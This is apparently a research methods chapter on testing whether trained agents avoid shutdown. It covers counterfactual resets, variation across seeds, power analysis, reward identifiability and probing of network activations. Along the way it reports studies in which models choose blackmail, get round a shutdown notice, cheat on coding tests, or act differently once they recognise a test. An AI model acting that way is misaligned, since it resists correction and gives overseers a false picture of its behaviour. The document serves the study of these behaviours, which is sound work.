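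It is also best to measure the behaviour soon after the change. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the action a web-browsing agent had chosen and ran the agent again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, and the pages it had reached in the two runs shared about half their words. A difference several steps later might therefore come from the pages the agent happened to visit. The experimenter can avoid this problem by recording the first action the agent takes from the fork.

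### When a reset misleads

Editing can create states that the agent could never reach, such as a board with a brick floating where no brick can be. The agent's behaviour in such a state may reveal very little about its behaviour elsewhere. In a small gridworld, a search can check whether any sequence of actions and ordinary events leads from the start to the edited state. In a larger environment, the experimenter can look through records of normal episodes for states that closely match the edited one.

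A reachable state can still be unfamiliar. For example, the training schedule deliberately left out the dark lamp at the fork. Here too, the experimenter can use a placebo by putting out the lamp of an alcove that never gave a reward and checking whether this disturbs the agent as much. Unfamiliar states do not always cause trouble. When Tosch and colleagues launched the ball at 72 different angles, the Breakout agent coped with most of them, including some that it may never have encountered in training.

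The agent's memory may contradict its new surroundings. An agent that has just seen a lit lamp may keep acting on that memory after the experimenter switches the lamp off. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a similar problem with transcripts. If an experimenter deletes an agent's mistake from its history but leaves the damage in place, the agent finds damage that its history doesn't explain. To check for a memory conflict in the lamp experiment, the experimenter can go back to a point before the agent first sees the lamp, switch it off there, and let the agent walk to the fork again. If the agent behaves as it did after the sudden change, a conflict with memory probably didn't cause that behaviour.

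A change to the state can also fail to reach the agent. In the maze game Amidar, Tosch and colleagues noticed that enemies follow a fixed list of positions, so an enemy that has been moved jumps back to its place on the list at the next step. An experimenter should therefore run the game for one step after an edit, confirm that the edit is still there, and compare what the agent observes in the two branches. Starting the agent in the hub with only one lamp lit will show whether it understands the lamps.

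A language model's written reasoning can provide a similar check. In another test by Aditya and Gerson, Kimi K2.5 edited a funding email for a company whose product was used to track an ethnic minority, and it often added a warning to investors. Telling the model that disclosure would seriously damage the company hardly changed how often it did this (64% and 65%). The model often mentioned the potential damage in its reasoning, so it had not overlooked it.

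Edited transcripts may look artificial to the model. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences discouraging blackmail had little effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. An experimenter who tested only handwritten sentences could wrongly conclude that the ideas in them did not matter.

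Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice such edits. They inserted text that argued against a model's usual preference on a harmless question, such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on where they were, and never flagged an untouched transcript. More thorough questioning raised the figure to 95% for altered reasoning. The model also returned to its usual preference without flagging anything in 25% of cases with altered reasoning and 28% of cases with an invented earlier reply. Asking the model is a useful check, but an edit may still have an unintended effect when the model reports nothing unusual.

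The experimenter must ask the model the same questions about untouched transcripts. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful coding transcripts, so its denials about edited ones are very weak evidence that it noticed the edits. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tells the model in advance that there is a 50% chance researchers wrote the start of its response, which gives it a fair basis for guessing. The experimenter should also inspect the exact text sent to the model. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the software that reloaded transcripts had added hidden formatting tags, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign that the text was not its own.

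Models can respond differently to the same passage depending on who appears to have written it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), in which models openly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory store than when it appeared in their own reasoning. Where possible, experimenters should therefore change only text that comes from outside the model, such as the email announcing its replacement.

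## Variation across random seeds and training runs

A counterfactual reset can measure very precisely how one trained agent responds to a change, but an agent trained with a different random seed might step onto the tile. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare a trained agent to a single laboratory rat, and the algorithm with all its settings fixed to a subspecies. Rats of one subspecies differ by birth and experience, and agents differ in the same ways because the seed fixes their initial weights and affects what they encounter. Testing one agent many times is therefore not enough to describe the algorithm's behaviour.

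### Episodes within runs within goals

A goal-randomization test trains several agents on each goal and tests each agent in many episodes. This is a nested design, since every episode belongs to one training run and every run belongs to one goal. Let Y_ij be the share of test episodes in which the agent from run j on goal i goes round the tile. A simple model is

Y_ij = μ + g_i + s_ij

Here μ is the average rate over all goals, g_i is how far goal i raises or lowers that rate, and s_ij is how far run j differs from the average for its goal.

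Analysis of variance separates the two sources of variation by comparing two mean squares. For k goals with n runs each,

MS_between = n × Σ(Ȳ_i − Ȳ)² / (k − 1)

MS_within = ΣΣ(Y_ij − Ȳ_i)² / (k(n − 1))

where Ȳ_i is the average for goal i and Ȳ is the average over all runs. MS_within estimates the variance between runs on the same goal. MS_between would not be zero even if the goal made no difference, because averages of n runs still vary by chance. Its expected value is the run variance plus n times the goal variance, so

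goal variance = (MS_between − MS_within)/n.

Suppose there are 5 runs per goal, MS_between is 0.20 and MS_within is 0.02. The goal variance is (0.20 − 0.02)/5 = 0.036 and the run variance is 0.02. The share of variance due to goals is 0.036/(0.036 + 0.02) = 0.64.

The precision of this share depends heavily on the number of goals. The 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.76 with 40 goals, and from about 0.30 to 0.93 with six goals and the same mean squares. Both intervals assume that the goal and run effects are normally distributed, which is doubtful when many rates are near 0% or 100%.

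The run component also includes chance variation in the test episodes. An agent with a true rate of 50% will show a different rate in each batch of 100 episodes, with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5/100 = 0.0025. At least 0.0175 of the 0.02 therefore comes from differences between the trained agents.

The model assumes that every run has its own seed. If the experimenter reuses seeds 1 to 5 for all forty goals, an odd initial network from seed 3 will affect forty runs, and the model needs another term for the seed.

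### Adding the value margin

A share of 0.64 shows that the goal matters, but it doesn't show why. Agents might take the detour less often when the best room is C simply because room C is hard to find. The experimenter can check this by adding the value margin as a predictor:

Y_ij = μ + βx_i + u_i + s_ij

In this version, x_i is 1 if goal i gives the detour a positive margin and 0 otherwise, μ is the average rate for goals where x_i is 0, and u_i is the remaining difference between goals.

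Suppose the margin is positive for three quarters of the goals, and agents take the detour 90% of the time for those goals and 50% of the time for the rest. Then β is 0.4, and the sign of the margin contributes a variance of 3/4 × 1/4 × 0.4² = 0.03. This is about five sixths of the original 0.036 variance between goals, leaving 0.006. If agents instead took the detour 80% of the time in both groups, β would be 0 and the whole 0.036 would remain. The share of 0.64 would be the same in both experiments, but only the first would support instrumental convergence.

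A small goal variance can also be misleading. If every sampled goal favours the detour, both instrumental convergence and habit predict that nearly all agents will take it, so detour rates will hardly differ between goals. A small goal variance counts against instrumental convergence only when the sample has enough goals with clearly negative margins and the agents are competent.

Adding goals usually improves the estimate of β more than adding runs on the same goals. With the variances above, 40 goals with five runs each give β a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points. Splitting the same 200 runs across 100 goals, with two runs each, reduces it to 2.9 points. Using 200 goals with one run each would reduce it to 2.6, but the experimenter could no longer separate the remaining differences between goals from differences between runs.

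### A thousand episodes from one model

A thousand test episodes from one trained model provide a thousand observations of that model but only one replicate for a claim about what the training produces, because they all share the same initial weights and training history.

Testing the same agent in extra episodes does little to improve the estimate of the average rate across training runs. For a goal on which the true rate averages 50% and varies between runs with a variance of 0.0175, testing one agent in 1,000 episodes estimates that average with a standard error of 13.3 percentage points. A million episodes would reduce the error only to 13.2 points. Testing ten agents in 100 episodes each reduces it to 4.5 points with the same total of 1,000 episodes.

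Tosch and colleagues used a nested design when they checked their rebuilt Atari games, training ten agents with each of three algorithms and testing every agent in thirty games. In Breakout, one seed produced an agent that scored very poorly in every trial, although others trained with the same algorithm did not. Anyone who had trained only that agent could have wrongly concluded from its thirty failures that the algorithm can't learn Breakout.

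Statistical tests across test items can hide variation between training runs. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model to decide whether to join a group conversation or stay silent. To measure how far the content of its written reasoning affected its decisions, they kept the first half of the reasoning or replaced it with filler, and compared the results. Three runs with the same reward gave effects of +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 points, each statistically significant across the test items.

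Treating the three runs as the sample gives an average effect of 2.9 points, with a 95% interval from about −20 to +26. A second reward, which added a bonus when the reasoning influenced the decision, gave effects of +8.0, +11.0 and +6.3. These look more consistent, but three runs per reward are too few to establish a difference between the rewards. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run should be the experimental unit when researchers compare rewards. The same reasoning applies to the shutdown experiments. A thousand episodes with Gemini 2.5 Pro show how that model behaves, but they provide very little evidence about what repeating its training would produce.

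### When runs disagree

If half the runs on a goal take the detour and half step onto the tile, a natural explanation is an accident of exploration or optimisation. The runs may also differ because only some agents learned the task. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained 100 agents on each of 59 simulated control tasks with the algorithms PPO and SAC. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed.

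Failed runs can make misbehaviour look rarer than it would be among capable agents. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a small study of reward hacking, found none in some short training runs, but points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, report ten runs of a coding agent trained without a penalty for cheating. Seven learned to cheat, two collapsed, and one was honest but passed its tests only 8% of the time. It would be wrong to count the last three as agents that resisted the temptation to cheat.

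The experimenter should therefore apply the competence check to every run. If the agents that step onto the tile also wander when they start in the hub, poor learning probably explains the disagreement. If they go straight to the best room, an accident at the fork is more likely.

Discarding the failed runs creates a different problem, selection bias. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers sometimes exclude poor performers because they know of genes that impair performance on the task, but that reinforcement learning has no comparable justification. At the fork, an agent that stumbled into the rooms early may have learned both to take the detour and to choose the best room, while one that settled on the tile may have learned neither. Keeping only competent agents would then raise the detour rate, whatever the goal. Starting some training episodes in the hub reduces this bias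 because every agent then gets some experience of the rooms. The results for all runs should still appear beside those for the competent ones.

Competent agents can also disagree because both actions have the same return. If the tile gives 0.9 per step, the best room gives 1 and γ is 0.9, both actions return 9, and the agents could split evenly without any of them making a mistake. Experimenters can test for this by comparing disagreement at different value margins. If behaviour follows the margin, as in the logistic curve used for the goal-randomization test, disagreement should be common near 0 and rare at large margins of either sign. If competent agents still split evenly at a margin of 9, an accident of training is the better explanation.

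### When runs agree

Instrumental convergence predicts that nearly all competent agents will take the detour to the hub when it clearly increases their reward. But runs that differ only in their seeds share an architecture, a reward function and often a dataset or a pretrained network. If the designers mistakenly left a bonus on the hub, fifty agents could all learn to go there because of it. Training another fifty would make the experimenter more certain of the behaviour, but the experimenter would have to change the reward to reveal the mistake.

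The runs in Jiang and colleagues' experiment had similar results because they shared a prompt that told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary" and allowed it to edit the test file. The agent cheated in seven runs under that instruction, which is weak evidence that cheating would be common without it.

A shared dataset can also make separate runs misbehave in similar ways. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes a language model that gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after being fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Different learning schedules produced much the same misalignment. The paper suggests that the runs may have found the same solution, or different solutions that all had the same problem. Changing the data would test the cause better than repeating the training with more seeds.

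Runs can also share more of their randomness than the experimenter realises. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed changed the initial weights of an image-and-text model but not the order of its training data, so the reported spread is probably too small. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three runs of a final training stage that began from the same checkpoint. Their accuracies ranged from 67.2% to 69.2%, but the paper states that this range does not measure variation in the full pipeline. If misbehaviour arose before a shared checkpoint, every run started from that checkpoint could inherit it.

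A common limitation of language-model research is that all the runs start from the same pretrained model, because repeating pretraining is so expensive. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a model to find items on computer screens, using three reinforcement-learning runs from an identical checkpoint. Accuracy differed by at most 0.9 points on each of three tests. Repeated evaluations of one trained model gave identical scores, so the differences came from training. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of at most about half a point among runs of a 32-billion-parameter coding model, and roughly 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter one. However, its breakdown of how programs failed includes a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so a stable overall score does not guarantee that the behaviour behind it is equally stable.

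Other language-model results are less reassuring. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the fine-tuning seed and found that training variation was about twice as large as the sampling error researchers usually report. The evaluation seed adds separate noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine existing models with twenty evaluation seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small benchmarks. An experimenter who retrains a model and tests each version once may mistake evaluation noise for variation between training runs.

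### How many runs to train

Results from a handful of seeds can mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs that differed only in their random seed, divided into two groups of five. The groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016). The test covered the whole learning curve, where neighbouring points are closely related, so the p-value may exaggerate how unusual the split was. The paper also found that researchers often reported only their best runs. In a shutdown experiment, this could easily hide the runs that misbehave.

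Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend power analysis, which calculates how many runs an experiment needs to detect a difference of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With the run variance of 0.02 from the worked example, σ is about 14 points. Each group then needs about 8 runs to detect a difference of 20 points and about 32 to detect one of 10. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a self-published book on language-model training, gives 16, 44 and 99 runs per group for differences of 5, 3 and 2 points, which matches this formula with σ at about 5 points. Verma also warns against estimating σ from fluctuations between checkpoints of one run.

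A pilot study can estimate σ, but a very small pilot may get it badly wrong. *CRAX* (2026) trained several algorithms with 20 seeds on eight simulated tasks. The half-width of the 95% interval fell from about 90% of the average score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with all 20, because the first few runs happened to agree. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% of the average after 20 seeds.

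For an average over runs, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard interval

Ȳ ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation between the runs and t is a multiplier that grows when there are few of them. It recommends bootstrap intervals for skewed results. These come from resampling the observed results many times, and the experimenter must resample whole runs. Resampling episodes would again treat one agent as many.

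An average can also hide two very different outcomes. In the driving task MountainCar, each run in *RLDISCOVER* (2026) either reached the goal with a score of about −130 or failed with exactly −200. An early sample of three runs included two failures and averaged −178.6. Ten runs of the same program also included two failures, but averaged −144.9. If 20% of runs fail, a sample of three will include at least two failures about one time in ten.

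Tanaka and Mahmood found that the distribution of results across runs had two peaks on several of their tasks and was skewed on others. On the pendulum task, a range of one standard deviation either side of the mean excluded all the failed runs. They recommend reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles, which show how widely runs differ. The standard error instead measures how precisely the experimenter knows the average, and it shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate even if 30% of them keep failing. With only five or ten runs, percentiles are unreliable, and it is better to show every run.

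Detour rates are likely to have two peaks, since most trained agents will nearly always go round the tile or nearly always take it. The experimenter can therefore classify each run as a detour or not, using the threshold of 90 episodes in 100 fixed before training. The Wilson interval suits such counts because it remains informative when every run has the same result. If all n runs take the detour, its lower limit at 95% confidence is n/(n + 3.84). *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports intervals of this kind for 50 training seeds, from 92.9% to 100% when every run succeeds and from 0% to 7.1% when none does.

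The table gives this lower limit for different numbers of runs. For comparison, the last column gives the margin of error for an average rate when the standard deviation between runs is 14 points.

| Runs on one goal | Lowest plausible share of runs if all take the detour | Margin of error for an average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | ±35 points |
| 5 | 57% | ±18 points |
| 10 | 72% | ±10 points |
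| 20 | 84% | ±7 points |
| 50 | 93% | ±4 points |

Even if all five runs produce the detour, the training procedure can still be one that produces it only slightly more than half the time. Five runs per goal may be enough in a test with forty goals, where the conclusion rests on all 200 runs. Measuring how reliably one reward function produces the detour requires at least twenty runs, and more if rare exceptions would be dangerous. For yes-or-no outcomes across many goals, a logistic model with separate terms for the value margin, the goal and the run usually fits better than analysis of variance, which assumes that runs vary equally on every goal.

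### One model followed through training

The October 2026 study of OLMo-3-7B-Think by Alparslan and colleagues used 76 test items but only one training run. The number of answers containing instrumentally convergent reasoning was 19 (25.0%) after supervised fine-tuning, rose to 35 (46.1%) near step 200 of reinforcement learning, and fell to 9 (11.8%) at the end.

The late fall in the count is more convincing than the peak. At step 175 the count was 26, and at step 275 it was 29, the same as just before reinforcement learning began. The peak therefore appears at only one checkpoint and could be partly chance. After step 450, the count fell at every checkpoint the team tested, from 27 to 24, 17, 14, 13 and finally 9.

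The two judge models also agreed least at the peak. Their agreement averaged 68.75%, but it was only 55% at step 200 and rose to 88% at the end. Some of that rise is automatic, because two judges who rarely give positive labels will usually agree on the negatives. If both had assigned positive labels at random at the reported rate, they would have agreed about 50% of the time at step 200 and 79% at the end, so their agreement at the peak was barely better than chance.

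Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the items explained the results. Some items used openly harmful language, some described a good cause, and some presented people as obstacles. These features together explained about 15% of the variance in scores within a checkpoint. The items never changed, so their wording alone could not have caused the fall, but the model might have become less sensitive to harmful wording. They found no consistent trend in that sensitivity, and the fall remained when they removed the part of the scores that tracked harmful wording. A more complicated effect of wording is still possible.

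The paper reports inconsistent p-values for the fall between supervised fine-tuning and the final model. The abstract gives 0.015 for a paired t-test and 0.03 for a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02. Switching from one-sided to two-sided tests would double the p-values, so it doesn't explain the gap between the two t-test figures. All four values are below 0.05, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion about these two checkpoints.

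But the p-values measure variation between test items, not between training runs. A further analysis fits a rise and a fall to the scores from the thirteen intermediate reinforcement learning checkpoints, treating them as independent observations. Each checkpoint starts from the previous one's weights, so a chance event early in training could affect many of them. With another seed, the peak might come at a different step or not appear. The larger OLMo-3 model also showed a fall between the two endpoints, but it went through the same training pipeline, and the team has not yet tested its intermediate checkpoints.

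Repeating the reinforcement learning several times from the same preference-tuned checkpoint would show how much the later trajectory varies. Measuring variation from the earlier stages would require repeating the fine-tuning and preference tuning as well, which would take much more compute.

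## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Suppose hundreds of agents, trained on many goals with many seeds, go round the tile when the detour increases their reward and step onto it otherwise. A sceptic could still deny that any of them goes round in order to reach the rooms. Three arguments support the sceptic, and they are strong if we can only watch a finished agent but much weaker if we trained it ourselves.

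### Many reward functions, one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and found a large set. Watching an agent in one environment reveals at best its policy there, so we can't tell which of these reward functions describes the agent's goal, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

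At the fork, suppose an agent goes round, enters room B and stays. With γ = 0.9, this policy is optimal whenever room B pays at least as much as the other two rooms and

0.1H + 0.9B ≥ T,

where H, B and T are the rewards per step in the hub, in room B and on the tile. Four very different reward functions meet both conditions.

| Reward per step (0 where not stated) | Return from going round | Return from the tile | What the detour is |
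|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in room B, 0.1 on the tile | 9 | 1 | A means of reaching room B |
| −1 on the tile | 0 | −10 | A way to avoid shutdown for its own sake |
| 1 in the hub | 1 | 0 | Rewarding in itself |
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 | No better or worse than the tile |

Behaviour reveals even less about the reward in places the agent never visits. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that this reward can be almost anything, as long as it is too low to attract the agent. If the reward is 1 in room B and 0 in the hub, the reward on the tile could be 0.8 or −1,000, so an observer can't tell an agent that slightly prefers to stay active from one that would give up nearly everything to do so.

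Further experiments remove much of this ambiguity. If the experimenter closes the rooms, an agent with the first reward function switches to the tile, while agents with the second and third keep going round. Amin and Singh (2016) prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions change the state needs only a small number of environments to recover the reward function as fully as possible. Even then, no experiment can rule out a reward of 0 everywhere, because it makes every policy optimal. Nor can any experiment detect whether all rewards have been multiplied by a positive number or had a constant added, because neither change affects what the agent does.

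If the episode ends at the tile, adding a positive constant to the rewards favours the detour, as do noise rewards with a positive average. Amin and Singh reasonably treat an added constant as only a change of units, but that does not hold in this case.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose partly at random, with better actions more likely but every action possible. The action probabilities give more information than the best action alone, but behaviour in one environment still leaves the reward undetermined by one free number per state, or six at the fork. Observing behaviour under the same reward with two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds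 that a single agent is enough if it adapts as its environment changes.

Behaviour alone can't always show whether an agent enters the hub as a means or as an end. Suppose a second reward function adds 9 for entering the hub, then subtracts 10 for leaving it or 1 for each step spent waiting there. At γ = 0.9 the later penalty is worth exactly 9 at the fork, so it cancels the bonus. An optimal agent would behave the same way under both reward functions in any building, although only the second rewards entering the hub. Amin and Singh's result excludes this case because their rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches. A different discount factor would expose the difference. At γ = 0.5 the penalty for leaving is worth only 5 at the fork, so the hub yields a net bonus of 4. But experimenters can't usually change the discount factor of a finished agent.

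### Dividing an agent into a goal and a planner

All these results assume that the agent pursues its reward well, or at least errs in a known way. An agent with a fixed habit does neither. If it keeps going round the tile after the rooms close, an experimenter using this method would infer that it prefers to avoid the tile, though it may have no preferences at all.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) does not assume that the agent is rational. It divides an agent into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Behaviour therefore does not restrict what the agent's goal could be unless we assume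 something about the planner.

At least four combinations produce the detour:

- A competent planner with a reward in room B.
- A planner that looks only one step ahead, with a reward for each act the agent in fact performs.
- A planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of 0 everywhere.
- A planner that always picks the worst course of action, with every reward in the first combination reversed.

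Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the competent planner and its reward over the other three combinations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. A program that produces the competent planner and its reward needs only a little more code to apply one to the other and produce the policy. It then needs only a little more to produce the second or third combination from the policy, so those two can never be much more complex than the competent planner and its reward. The fourth combination only adds a minus sign to each of the two.

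Armstrong and Mindermann go further for humans, conjecturing that the sensible combination is much more complex than the others because it has to specify which human choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Their main support is how much people disagree about what is rational. The conjecture does not carry over well to the fork, where "find the best route to room B" is a very short program. There, the combinations are closer to equally simple, and even that is uncertain, because a change of programming language can easily add or remove ten bits. If each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's prior probability, ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth.

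The odd combinations are more plausible for a small trained network than for a person. Nobody believes that a person has no preferences and merely carries out a policy, but a planner that ignores rewards describes a network with a fixed habit. A reward for each act is close to the ordinary explanation that the designers rewarded the detour itself. Watching the agent in more environments may not rule these combinations out. If the agent takes the tile whenever the rooms are closed, a planner that ignores rewards still fits its behaviour, with a slightly longer policy.

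### A table of learned responses

Such a policy could be a table with one line for each situation. The philosopher Ned Block used this idea in 1981 to argue that a machine without intelligence could hold an intelligent conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything said so far. The same argument applies to the fork. Every series of tests is finite, so a table with the right entry for each test could give the same answers as an agent that works out the consequences of its actions. But a table doesn't represent anything as useful, so no series of behavioural tests can prove that the agent works out consequences.

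The fork has 2⁵ = 32 versions, since each of the three lamps can be on or off, the floor can be either of two colours, and the sign may or may not show a hub bonus. A table that lists the right choice, "round" or "tile", for each version would pass every test built from them.

The argument is valid, but the table it requires quickly becomes enormous. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) points out that a table covering every conversation of realistic length would be finite but far too large for the observable universe, because its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. The table for the fork is smaller, but it also grows exponentially with the number of features. A network with a million 32-bit weights can store 32 million bits. A table for 25 on-off features has 2²⁵ entries, about 33.6 million, and each takes at least one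 bit, so the network couldn't store an arbitrary table of that size.

### What the experimenter can add

An experimenter who trained the agent already knows the training reward, so the first argument doesn't apply to that reward. The agent may still have learned a different goal, as the CoinRun agent apparently did. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must make assumptions about the planner that no observation can supply. The experimenter already has some of this information, because the code shows that training strengthens actions with high returns rather than low ones. But the code doesn't show how the trained network chooses its actions.

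A lookup table is harder to defend as an explanation when the agent succeeds in new situations. Suppose an agent makes the right choice between two options in each of twenty mazes unlike any in its training. A table with no entries for these mazes would have to guess, and would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts. Anyone who still thinks the agent uses a table has to explain how the correct entries got there. Aaronson describes a similar reply to sceptics about machine intelligence, which is that explaining how a compact program could do so well would require supposing that it represents abstract concepts and has some capacity for reasoning. He finds the reply interesting but doesn't commit to it.

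However, a simple rule could produce the same behaviour without planning. The rule "go round if any lamp is lit" covers thousands of new mazes and requires no knowledge of what the rooms are for. Behaviour in a new situation can be evidence against this rule only if the rule and the plan would lead to different actions there, as they would if a lamp were lit above a room whose door was bricked up. It is also hard to know what is new to a language model, since some models had already seen the standard mathematics problems used to test them.

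Failed predictions are more informative than successful ones. Suppose three hypotheses about a trained agent are equally likely at first: it goes round to get the reward in the rooms, it goes round out of fixed habit, or it follows lit lamps. The reward and lamp hypotheses each predict with 95% probability that the agent will switch to the tile when the lamps go out, while the habit hypothesis gives this a probability of 5%. If the agent switches, the probability that it acts for the reward rises from 33% to 49%. Repeating the test can never raise it above 50%, because the reward and lamp hypotheses make the same prediction every time. If the agent still goes round, the probability that it acts for the reward falls to 5%.

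Even a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of its supporting assumptions is wrong. One such assumption is that the agent could see the lamps and had learned what they mean. The competence checks and placebo changes described earlier are meant to test these assumptions.

### Claims about training and claims about agents

The claim that training reinforced the detour for its later reward is a training-level claim, about how the reward and environment shape the resulting policy. The experimenter sets the reward and environment and can observe the policy, so a retraining ablation tests the claim directly.

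None of the three arguments rules out this test. The experimenter set the reward, so nobody has to infer it. The claim isn't about how the agent chooses, so the test doesn't require separating the agent's goal from its planner. And if every trained agent turned out to be a lookup table, the claim could still be true, since training would have filled in the tables according to which actions earned reward. The remaining obstacles are practical. For example, outsiders can't repeat the training of a commercial language model.

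An agent-level claim also requires the agent to represent the detour as useful for its goal. Two agents can behave identically in every test even if only one has such a representation, so those tests cannot tell them apart. Behaviour can still make the claim more or less plausible. An agent that adapts correctly to many unfamiliar mazes is probably doing something like planning, and one that walks into bricks probably isn't. But settling the claim requires evidence from the computation that produces the agent's choice.

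Experimenters test an agent in only a few circumstances, and they ask how it chooses in order to predict what it will do in the others. After finding a new route around the tile, an agent that steps on the tile out of habit will probably keep doing so, while one that steps on it to reach the rooms will probably take the new route if it is better. If two agents really would do the same thing in all possible circumstances, the difference in how they choose seems not to matter for most practical purposes.

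Behaviour alone also cannot explain the late fall in instrumentally convergent reasoning that Alparslan and colleagues observed. They point out that the model may have started to reason this way less often, or that training may have made it less likely to express such reasoning while leaving the underlying representations in place. One group of their test items measures reasoning about appearing aligned for strategic purposes. A measured fall in this kind of reasoning is especially hard to interpret, because a model that had become better at appearing aligned would also produce one.

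### Looking for the benefit inside the network

Déletang and colleagues experimented on agents only from the outside, but noted that an analyst could also intervene directly on an agent's internal state. To do this at the fork, the experimenter would first record the network's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, in many versions of the fork, and train a simple classifier called a probe to predict from them whether the detour leads to reward. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, the experimenter would leave the fork unchanged, with the rooms open and the lamp lit, and shift the activations towards the pattern that usually occurs when the detour leads to no reward. If the agent now steps onto the tile, the representation probably contributes to its choice.

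The probe has to distinguish reward from the lamps that signal it. If the two always occur together in the recordings, the experimenter may mistake a representation of lamps for one of reward, so the recordings should include lit rooms that the agent can't enter and dark rooms where it has learned to expect reward. A shift of the same size in a random direction serves as a control, since any large disturbance might send the agent onto the tile.

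Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box stuck. The training algorithm was model-free and nobody had built a planning procedure into the network. But the researchers could use probes to decode from its activations which squares the agent would later cross and where it would push the boxes. When they altered those activations, the agent changed its route to match. It also solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving, as one would expect of a planner.

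This is good evidence that a table or a simple habit doesn't explain the agent's play, and behaviour alone could not have provided it. It falls short of a test of instrumental convergence, because the researchers studied one kind of network in one game and looked for the concepts they expected to find. A representation of where the agent will go also doesn't show why it goes there. To support an agent-level claim about shutdown, an experimenter would have to find something in the network that tracks how much staying active helps, show that it changes when the goal changes, and show that the detour changes with it. This would be even harder in language models, because the same activations take part in many different tasks.

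### Agents that recognise a test

A two-line lookup table would defeat most behavioural tests if it made the agent step onto the tile during a test and go round it otherwise. A small gridworld agent is unlikely to learn this policy, since its tests look like its training. Language models may be more likely to learn something similar, because they are trained on a great deal of text about how people test language models.

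In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing. This shows that the model can recognise tests when asked, but not that it behaves differently when it recognises one.

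Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment suggests that recognising a test can greatly change a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. But Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model wrote and did not control what it believed, so the comparison has the same weakness as watching agents in the grass-and-sand maze. Something else in a run might have made the model both more suspicious and less inclined to blackmail.

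The 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common after Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to recognising artificial scenarios. This is stronger evidence that recognition had been limiting the misbehaviour, but it is not conclusive. The same representations may also carry a more general sense that something is wrong, and removing that could make a model behave worse in real use too.

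Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini suspected that it was facing a puzzle, and this seems to have encouraged it to look for a way round the notice. An experimenter therefore can't assume that the rate of misbehaviour outside tests is higher or lower than the measured rate.

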